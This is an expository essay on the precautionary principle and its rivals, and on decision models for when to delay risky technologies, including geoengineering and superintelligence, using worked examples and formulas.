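A precautionary rule gives regulators little guidance unless it specifies the harm, the evidence required and the response. Suppose a law tells regulators to respond when two animal studies link a pesticide to cancer, but does not specify the response. One regulator could ban the pesticide while another ordered a third study, and both would have obeyed the law. If the law requires a ban but sets no standard of evidence, the manufacturer can demand proof while its opponents rely on a rumour. If the law does not define harm, nobody knows whether a few dead beetles are enough to trigger the ban.

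Turner and Hartzell found that the Wingspread version leaves all three parts vague. Large-scale pesticide spraying can harm the environment, but it is unclear whether using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden counts as harm. People's intuitions about harm have also been wrong. For many years they thought forest fires always damaged the environment, which ecologists now deny. The remedy could be to give up the activity, make an accident less likely, limit the damage or prepare to repair it afterwards. The Wingspread version also gives no guidance when human health and the environment conflict, as they might if a genetically modified (GM) crop relieved hunger but damaged wildlife.

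Making the rule precise creates new problems. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a precaution could always cause a catastrophe itself. Requiring stronger evidence avoids this difficulty, but if the standard is too high, the rule no longer applies when scientists are uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it.

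Some regulators have found a workable standard between these extremes. Toxicologists often set the human limit for a chemical by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. If animals tolerate 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the human limit is 0.05. The rule is clear enough to apply, and regulators can change the factor when better evidence arrives. This works because they can test the chemical on something before people are exposed to it. For a technology that affects the whole planet at once, they need another way to decide when precaution applies.

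### Taleb's version: only against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues reserve the principle for risks of what they call ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss, such as human extinction. They argue that people should not take an action suspected of risking severe harm that could spread through the whole system unless they are nearly certain it is safe. For risks of local harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

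The distinction depends partly on how large one event can be relative to the total. No person weighs as much as ten average adults, so one unusually heavy person hardly affects the total weight of a large crowd. But one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. Statisticians call the distribution of weight thin-tailed and that of wealth fat-tailed. When harm is fat-tailed, one disaster can do more damage than all the smaller ones combined, so a long period without a disaster is poor evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, which followed decades of apparent stability.

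Connections between places can produce fat tails, because a failure in one place can set off failures elsewhere. One advantage of basing precaution on whether harm could spread is that scientists can often judge this even under ignorance, when they cannot list all the possible outcomes. For example, they know that a self-replicating organism can travel before they know what it will do.

Taleb and colleagues use the test to distinguish nuclear power from GM crops. A reactor accident can do great damage, but the damage is mostly local and well studied, so they think governments can weigh the risks and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power. They would apply the precautionary principle to GM crops because these can breed with wild plants and spread too far to be recalled. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety usually dies out locally before it can spread, but modern agriculture can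 put a new gene into crops around the world within a few years. By 2014, GM varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American maize.

The argument is weaker for GM crops than for an engineered virus. A plant's ability to spread does not show that it could cause ruin, and maize survives poorly without farmers. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM food was riskier to eat than conventional food. Taleb and colleagues would reply that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But that would be equally true of any new crop that farmers grow worldwide, including one bred by traditional methods, so they still need a reason to think that genetic engineering makes ruin a real possibility. They claim that engineers change many interdependent parts of an organism at once, but other scientists dispute this.

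Their mathematics is also too strong. They treat ruin as an infinite loss, because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss:

p × ∞ = ∞

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, no finite benefit can outweigh the risk of it. But if refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, however small, the expected loss from refusing is infinite too. The expected loss is the same for a one in a trillion chance of extinction as for a one in ten chance. A rule against ruin therefore has to compare probabilities, or at least exclude negligible ones.

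Taleb and colleagues exclude the risk from ordinary natural variation, which they treat as practically zero because life has survived it for some three billion years and "otherwise we would not be here". As with the particle collisions, that survival is weak evidence because of observer selection, since we could not have observed a history in which life died out. Taleb and colleagues also argue that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, but ruin is not certain if the risk falls fast enough.

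### Gardiner's version: the best worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner started instead from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. People using it need to know the possible outcomes and be able to rank them, but they do not need probabilities.

Maximin is absurdly cautious when applied to every decision. Suppose one option scores 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another scores 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst score is higher. If there is a 99 per cent chance of good conditions, the first option scores 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. Choosing the first therefore means giving up nearly eight points on average to avoid a 1 per cent chance of scoring one point less.

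Gardiner therefore adopted conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, people should use maximin only if:

- they cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very unreliable estimates;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes;
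- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate policy may also qualify, and that most disputes about it are over whether the conditions hold.

Without the conditions, maximin may not even be the cautious choice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Officials could add iron acetate, which might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

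| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best result officials could have had in the same circumstances. Adding iron can leave them at most 5 points short of that best result, while doing nothing can leave them 7 points short, because iron might have saved the lake. Minimax regret therefore favours adding iron. Both rules have supporters who consider them precautionary. Gardiner's version would not apply here, because doing nothing does not guarantee an acceptable result.

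Steel objects that the conditions leave only easy cases. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule would support it. Gardiner hoped to start from these cases and work outwards to harder ones, but they do not show which rule to follow when a precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions even about the central cases. It argues that several practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices by how precautionary they are.

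Precaution is also difficult when experts disagree. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats the precautionary principle as a rule for judging each policy by the most pessimistic expert's opinion, and notes that this can make people act against their earlier plans. Suppose a patient has swallowed poison A, B or C. Two experts, Ana and Ben, agree that there is a one in three chance it was A. If it wasn't A, Ana thinks it was B and Ben thinks it was C. A red antidote works against A and C, and a blue one works against B and C.

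The more pessimistic estimate for each antidote is a one in three chance of working for red and two in three for blue, so the doctor plans to use blue. But a test will soon show whether the poison was C. If it was, both antidotes work. If it was not, Ben will be certain that it was A, so the pessimistic estimate for blue will fall to zero while red's stays at one in three, and the doctor will prefer red. She planned to use blue even though she knew in advance that no test result could make it the better choice.

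Some philosophers would give worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this policy from a dislike of unknown probabilities and argues that it is a better basis for precaution. This seems right for catastrophes, since a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would be a strong reason for caution even if we knew that figure was exact.

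For dangers that nobody has listed, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a formal condition for preferring a familiar option over an unfamiliar one. In simplified form, let K be the weighted advantage of the unfamiliar option across all the outcomes people can list. Let μ be the weight they give to outcomes they have not listed, and d the least amount by which the familiar option would be better in those cases. They should choose the familiar option if:

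μ × d > K

If K is 10 and μ is 5 per cent, the familiar option would have to be more than 200 points better in the unlisted cases. The formula shows what a cautious person has to assume, but it cannot supply the values of μ and d. It supports caution only if surprises are usually unpleasant, which is more plausible for a new organism in an ecosystem than for a new mathematical method.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

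Sunstein mainly criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version, applied consistently, forbids every option, because both regulating and not regulating can cause harm.

The usual reply is that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to serious dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. But restricting the rule is not enough, because some precautions could also have serious effects. Steel considers several solutions to this problem and finds most of them inadequate. A minimum standard of evidence fails if the dangers of the precaution also meet it. Other philosophers have proposed considering only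 the danger that a precaution is meant to prevent. Under this proposal, a surgeon prescribing antibiotics to prevent infection could leave resistant bacteria out of the decision. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible harm just because the precaution causes it.

His own solution is to require that precautions be proportionate in two ways. The rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it, and people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

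Suppose a village's wells contain arsenic. Under a rule that forbids anything that might conceivably cause serious illness, the village must close the wells. But the villagers might then drink from ponds full of germs, so the same rule also forbids closing the wells. Steel would choose the weakest standard of evidence that avoids this contradiction. If the village requires credible scientific evidence of serious illness, it still has to deal with the arsenic. Closing the wells is forbidden if there is credible evidence that the pond water is dangerous, but filtering the well water is allowed if there is no such evidence against the filters. If trucking in clean water is also allowed but costs more, the village should choose the filters.

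This is the most useful answer to Sunstein because it makes people examine the remedy as carefully as the technology. It also shows that a precaution need not be a ban. But it is limited when every option carries a similarly credible risk of catastrophe. Raising the standard of evidence can leave only one risk that meets it, but by then scientists may have nearly proved that risk. If the standard stays lower, the principle cannot justify any of the options. Steel accepts that the principle sometimes cannot help, and says it cannot justify a pre-emptive war if no version of it consistently recommends that war.

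### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle has a logical problem. He showed that certain precise versions of it contradict ordinary standards of rational choice. Under one such version, people should always prefer the option with the lower chance of a fatal outcome, and regard two options as equally good if that chance is the same.

The second half of Peterson's precautionary rule is inconsistent with the principle that, if everything else is equal, an option that makes a good outcome more likely is better. Suppose two drugs each have a one in a million chance of killing the patient, but one cures 60 per cent of patients and the other 40 per cent. The rule treats them as equally good, even though the first is more likely to cure the patient.

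A defender of precaution can easily drop the requirement to treat the two drugs as equal and use their benefits to break the tie, so Peterson also attacked a version without that requirement. In doing so, he assumed, roughly, that improving the other outcomes can always make up for a small enough increase in the chance of disaster. Someone who thinks nothing can compensate for extinction will reject this assumption, but they must then explain why they accept tiny risks of extinction in daily life.

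The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem argued in 2017 that Peterson's proof assumes people can list the outcomes, compare their probabilities and rank the outcomes by value, whereas the precautionary principle is mainly for situations where they cannot. Peterson replied that a similar proof could probably cover values that people cannot compare, but Boyer-Kassem doubted it.

Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) settled much of this dispute in Peterson's favour. Stewart proved similar results without assuming that people can compare every probability or rank every outcome. He also argued that a principle designed for severe uncertainty should still lead to sensible decisions when some probabilities are comparable. But he conceded that a defender of such a principle might reject the rule about equal chances of disaster, on which his first theorem depends.

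These proofs are a serious problem for anyone who wants a single rule that puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else, but much less of a problem for Steel, who weighs the downsides of a precaution and changes the standard of evidence from case to case. But his version requires judgement, and two people who apply it honestly may disagree.

### The proactionary principle

The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed an opposing rule, the proactionary principle. He argues that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, perhaps even critical, to humanity. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. In his view, they should rely on the available science instead of public fears, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm.

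His supporters can point out that most useful inventions were poorly understood at first, and that studying every consequence in advance may be impossible. Researchers might have to simulate the entire biosphere, for example, to predict everything a new organism would do. But the difficulty of predicting the consequences also makes an irreversible release more worrying.

More's demand for proportion resembles Steel's, and careful supporters of either principle might often reach the same decision. They would disagree mainly when evidence was scarce, because More would let the inventor proceed while the Wingspread group would make the inventor wait. More's approach suits steps that people can undo, but the case for placing the burden of proof on the inventor is much stronger where trial and error cannot work. More's rule also has the gaps Manson found in the precautionary principle, because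 someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies a restriction and how severe the restriction may be.

### Which mistakes have regulators made?

Regulators can restrict something harmless, which is a false positive, or allow something harmful, which is a false negative. If allowing a harmful product does 20 times as much damage as restricting a harmless one, a restriction is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The right policy depends on how much damage each mistake does as well as how often it happens.

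Critics have often claimed that precaution leads to many false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined this claim in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms, then checked whether a government had regulated on precautionary grounds and whether the danger had turned out not to exist. They concluded that only four cases were false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still undecided, or governments had not regulated.

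The swine flu case shows that false alarms can do harm. American officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918 and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The saccharin scare mostly cost money. Rats that ate large amounts of the sweetener developed bladder cancer, but later research showed that the mechanism behind those cancers did not apply to humans.

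Hansen and Tickner's review is good evidence that critics had exaggerated their list of examples, but weaker evidence that false positives are rare. The sample contained only cases that somebody had already complained about, and useful products that companies abandoned because they expected a ban are hard to list. Four out of 88 is also not an error rate for precautionary regulation, because estimating one would require a sample drawn from all such regulations. Some classifications depended on judgement, and Tickner was not neutral, since he had attended the Wingspread meeting. Counting cases also gives a minor mistake the same weight as one that kills thousands of people.

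Japan may have made a deadly mistake after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, when it gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi report that electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and much less in others, depending partly on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. They used these differences to estimate how prices affected electricity use, and how the price increases affected deaths at different temperatures.

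"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle: Evidence from Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident" found that when electricity prices rose, people used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather, probably because homes were heated less. It estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which contained 28 per cent of Japan's population. For comparison, it cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

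This is fairly strong evidence that expensive electricity killed people, but it does not show exactly how many lives a different nuclear policy would have saved. Fuel prices and exchange rates also affected electricity bills, and Japan would have had to close some reactors for inspection anyway. The study did not estimate the chance that continued operation would have led to another accident, but it also left out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse. It is also debatable whether the shutdown was an application of the precautionary principle, since it followed an actual disaster. The principle appeared in the title of the working paper but not in that of the version published in 2021.

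The Japanese deaths are evidence against using strict precaution for mainly local dangers, a use that Taleb and colleagues also oppose. The deaths are much weaker evidence against using it for dangers that could spread everywhere, for which regulators have no comparable record of shutdowns and deaths.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a hard test for all these versions, because both using it and refusing it could do great harm. In the most widely discussed method, aircraft would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did much the same and lowered the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

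The particles could also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. The spraying would be easy to stop, and the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. But if people used them to hide several decades of warming and then stopped suddenly, most of that warming could return within a decade or two. Without the particles, however, people would bear the full warming, which might be worse than most models predict.

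Interest in the technology grew in 2025, while governments disagreed about how to treat it. In May, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £56.8 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. In June, Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to change the weather or climate. In October, the company Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and ways of spreading them. The European Commission's scientific advisers had recommended a moratorium on deployment in December 2024, though they did not oppose all research.

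The Rio version does not help us decide whether to use or refuse the technology. Climate change threatens serious and irreversible damage, so a supporter could argue that uncertainty about the particles is no reason to delay using them. An opponent could argue that the same uncertainty is no reason to delay a ban. The Wingspread version puts the burden of proof on people who propose to spray the particles, but also on people who burn fossil fuels, and neither group could meet it.

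For Taleb and colleagues, using particles to change the whole atmosphere would clearly pose a systemic risk. They also argue that doubts about climate models should make people more cautious about emissions, because greater uncertainty makes extreme warming more likely. Their rule therefore covers both risks. If deep cuts in emissions can still prevent ruin, they can recommend the cuts and reject the particles. But if some risk of ruin remains with or without the particles, they have to compare the probabilities, which their rule was meant to avoid.

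Maximin depends entirely on the worst cases people imagine. If the worst case is −100 without spraying and −120 with it, the rule rejects spraying. If better safeguards against a sudden stop raise the second figure to −90, the rule recommends spraying, even though nobody has learned how likely either disaster is. Gardiner's conditions require an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum, and neither spraying nor refusing to spray does so by itself.

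Steel's requirements are more useful because they extend the comparison to other remedies. Immediate deployment probably fails his consistency test, since credible evidence suggests it could cause some of the harms people want to prevent. Cutting emissions can pass, but the Japanese deaths suggest that the method matters. A policy that leaves poor people unable to heat their homes could fail for the same reason as closing the village's wells, but cheap clean energy would not.

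Small outdoor experiments are easier to justify. Releasing a few kilograms of particles poses almost no direct danger to the climate, and researchers can learn how the particles form and move. Critics worry more that research might weaken the political effort to cut emissions, or create companies and officials with an interest in deployment, which would make the technology harder to stop later. Those are reasons for public control of the research and limits on private companies, but they do not require a ban on every experiment. Small experiments could not, however, show how the monsoon would respond to years of global cooling. To learn that directly, researchers would need a trial so large and long that it would be hard to distinguish from deployment.

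## When is waiting worth what it costs?

Refusing a technology for now, unlike refusing it forever, leaves open the choice to use it later. A government that declines to put reflective particles in the stratosphere this year can still do so next year, when it may know more about how they would affect the monsoon, but the planet will keep warming in the meantime. To decide whether the wait is worthwhile, people have to compare what they would learn or prepare with what they would lose. Unlike maximin, this comparison needs at least rough probabilities.

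### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. Developers who wait a year can still build, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. Someone who compares only the average costs and benefits of building now will build too readily, because they leave out the value of being able to decide later with better information, which economists call option value.

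Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that causes a single loss of 200 once people deploy it. Deploying now is worth:

10 + 10 − (0.1 × 200) = 0

Never deploying is also worth 0, so someone who had to choose now or never would have no reason to prefer either. But suppose people can wait one period and learn for certain whether the flaw exists. Nine times in ten they will find that it doesn't, deploy the technology, and gain 10 in the period that remains. Otherwise they will abandon it. Waiting is then worth:

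0.9 × 10 = 9

In the nine cases out of ten where the technology is harmless, waiting gives up one period's benefit of 10, an average loss of 9 across all ten cases. In the tenth case, waiting avoids a net loss of 180, an average gain of 18 across all ten.

The research has to be good, however. If it detects only half of real flaws, there is a 5 per cent chance that the flaw exists and nobody finds it. Deploying whenever the research finds nothing is worth:

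(0.9 × 10) + 0.05 × (10 − 200) = −0.5

People would do better to abstain, even though the research had found nothing wrong. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the research detects more than about 53 per cent of real flaws.

If they wait without learning or preparing anything, deploying in the second period is worth 10 − 20 = −10. This is worse than deploying at the start, because they have lost one period's benefit and still face the whole risk. Delay therefore helps only if people learn or prepare while they wait. Preparation alone can be enough. If engineers use the time to reduce the possible loss from 200 to 50, deploying afterwards is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

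The answer also depends on how long the benefits last. If the technology yields 10 in each of eleven periods, deploying now and waiting for a perfect test are both worth 90. With more than eleven periods, deploying now is better. The benefits of a long-lived technology can make up for a loss of 200, but not for human extinction, because extinction would end the benefits too.

### How quickly should a risky technology spread?

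Governments and companies can also adopt a technology in some industries before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out how fast they should do so. In its economic model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If this happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of schools, which might be unable to stop students using chatbots even after the chatbots had clearly harmed learning.

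A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

gain per year > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the total future loss if it can't.

As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so μ falls. Suppose μ starts at 20 per cent and people think a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. Then μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. Meanwhile, the new technology improves relative to the old one, so the gain from switching rises. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up.

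Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that the harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-improving technology would do much more damage in later years. If people discount the future at 4 per cent a year, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at 2.6 per cent adds up to about 71 in today's terms, while one that grows at 3.8 per cent adds up to 500. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie so far ahead that postponing adoption by a few years sacrifices only a small share of them.

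The table applies their formula to their illustrative numbers, which assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back.

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
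| Half have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

When the technology improves faster, the first sectors should adopt it earlier because the gains soon become large, but the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage should wait much longer. This result depends on the possible damage exceeding the benefits. Where the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

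The sectors that could do the least harm to society should adopt a new technology first. Without regulation, companies would adopt it too early, and perhaps in the wrong order, because they consider only the harm they would suffer themselves. AI-generated disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax at the same rate on every sector would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could instead let low-risk sectors adopt when they choose and bar the others until a set date. Regulators would need to know roughly where the greatest harm could occur, which is easier than knowing how likely it is.

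They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They treat damage as something that more output could make up for, which is a reasonable way to count lost jobs or disrupted factories but a poor way to count extinction. They also say faster adoption could be the better policy if regulation prevented the harmful uses.

### When people can learn only by using the technology

In this model, people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. With the slower technology in the table, no sector adopts it for 18 years, yet people become steadily more confident that it is safe. That assumption is reasonable if laboratory work would reveal the harmful uses, but not if they would appear only once millions of people had the technology. In that case, people would learn nothing about the danger by waiting 18 years, and would give up the technology's benefits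 for nothing.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, takes up the same problem. How well an experiment works depends on whether the harm stays in proportion to its size. In the two-period example, suppose people try the technology at a tenth of full scale, gain 1 instead of 10, and find out whether it has the flaw. If the flaw costs only 20 at that scale, the plan is worth:

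1 − (0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 10) = 8

This is nearly as good as learning the truth for free. But if even a small trial can set off the whole loss, as a self-copying organism might, the plan is worth −9:

1 − (0.1 × 200) + 10 = −9

The last term is 10 because the loss happens only once, so people could go on using the technology afterwards. For a technology of this kind, waiting helps only if researchers can study the danger without creating it, perhaps by working on the parts separately or on a version that cannot spread. If they can't, people have to choose between taking the step without understanding the danger and giving it up.

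### State risk and step risk

People may also be in danger while they wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, like the chance of nuclear war while countries keep large arsenals. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as creating the first superintelligent AI. Delay can reduce a step risk by giving researchers time to make the transition safer, but it also prolongs exposure to state risks.

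Let p be the step risk if people take the step now, p′ the step risk if they take it a year later, and s the state risk during that year. Suppose that a successful step would end the state risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − p if they act now. If they wait, they have to survive both the year and the later step, so they should wait if:

(1 − s)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

Multiplying out the left side and rearranging gives:

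p − p′ > s(1 − p′)

When the step risk is small, the right side is close to s, so people should wait as long as another year cuts the step risk by more than the state risk it adds.

Suppose the step risk is 20 per cent today and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, while the state risk is 0.2 per cent a year. The first year of waiting lowers the step risk by 2 percentage points and adds less than 0.2 points of state risk, so it is worthwhile. After about 22 years the step risk has fallen to just under 2 per cent. Another year of waiting would then add about as much risk as it removed, so people should go ahead. Their total chance of catastrophe, including the years of waiting, is about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if they had gone ahead immediately.

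The rule covers only the next year, so it can mislead people if research progresses unevenly. If safety researchers need ten years to build their tools before they can lower the risk of taking the step at all, someone following the rule would take the step at once, when they should compare the state risk over all ten years with the reduction they expect at the end.

McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, starting from 50 per cent. By his estimate, if natural disasters were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added. But war and engineered diseases are much larger risks than natural disasters, and superintelligence might reduce them too. If these other risks added up to more than one percentage point a year, hurrying would be safer by McAleese's figures. He calls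 his estimates very uncertain, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) balances the same two quantities. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

State risk counts against waiting only if the new technology would remove it. CERN's collider could not have stopped an asteroid or a nuclear war, so another year of safety reviews would have delayed some discoveries in physics without leaving anyone exposed to those dangers for longer. Advocates of superintelligence can argue that delay is dangerous because they expect superintelligence to solve many other problems. Anyone who doubts that it would solve them should also doubt this argument for haste.

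### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the idea of state risk to technology as a whole. It assumes that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends on which technologies exist. The total risk is then roughly the sum, over all stages of development, of the yearly risk at each stage times the number of years spent there. Faster progress shortens every stage, just as faster research shortens the wait for a defence against a single dangerous technology.

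The faster transition would bring people to the safer stage sooner. Those living through it might still think it was making them less safe, because the dangerous technologies would also arrive sooner and the yearly risk would rise more quickly at first. If there is no safer stage, and the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe will come eventually at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a safer stage. As people become richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to sacrifice more for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. This requires that the value of extra spending decline quickly enough and that somebody use the wealth to reduce risk.

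According to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to this last assumption as it appeared in a 2020 version of the argument. He said it treats safety policy as if the whole world made one decision together, when two rich governments that fear each other may instead spend their wealth on an arms race. The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to a *Summary* of his work, that the 2020 model made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. In the 2024 model, technology raises the risk directly, and its developers believe this answers Thorstad's objection.

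They also give an example in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Suppose safety improves over time, however fast technology advances, perhaps because institutions need decades to adapt. Let the yearly risk be A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)⁰·⁵, the risks add up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)¹·⁵, the sum is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

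Speed has a different effect when the danger comes from taking steps. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them sooner does not change the total risk. But the risk per experiment may rise when people run many at once, for example because inspectors cannot keep up. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage on this case from the December 2025 version of the paper. People should then limit how fast they go, but as long as some state risk exists, the safest speed is still above zero.

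For example, suppose people need to do 100 experiments to reach safety, and face a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year until they finish. Suppose also that the yearly risk from the experiments is 0.002 per cent times the square of the number they do each year.

| Experiments per year | Years needed | Yearly risk from experiments | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.002% | 18% |
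| 10 | 10 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Nearly all the danger comes from the long wait if we run one experiment a year, and from the experiments themselves if we run 100 a year.

In the abstract of their paper's 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in a world that already has dangerous technologies, but a much weaker one against pausing a single technology, because the result applies to speeding up everything together.

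### What people lose by waiting

A delay also postpones cures and higher incomes. Let B be the benefits people lose by waiting another year, and V the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The stopping rule then becomes, approximately:

fall in step risk > state risk + (B ÷ V)

If someone values each of the first 50 years of a technology's benefits equally and ignores the rest, a year's delay loses them 2 per cent of the total. They should not accept that loss to lower step risk by one percentage point. Someone who values each of the next million years equally loses only a millionth of the total. For this reason, Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who care about all future generations could favour even very long delays if these lowered existential risk.

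In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the benefits and dangers of faster science. He estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster biology may also help someone build a deadly virus sooner. Leaving aside human extinction, he found that science remains worth accelerating unless the new dangers raise the world's yearly death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 12 million extra deaths a year at today's population.

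Clancy relied on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants to estimate the size of the danger. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated for months but still disagreed. The median specialist gave a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. Clancy calculated that the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did.

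The specialists and the superforecasters both forecast too few deaths short of extinction to outweigh the benefits of science, so their disagreement matters mainly for the risk of extinction. On the specialists' figures, accelerating science does more harm than good in one version of Clancy's model if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. If the risk were 140 times lower and nothing else changed, that threshold would be about 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their record is on short-term questions, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

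Clancy asked whether to speed science up, and an argument against doing so does not by itself justify slowing it down. He also notes that delay could prevent a disaster rather than just postpone it, if AI researchers develop a defence against engineered viruses in the meantime.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

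He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If creating it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

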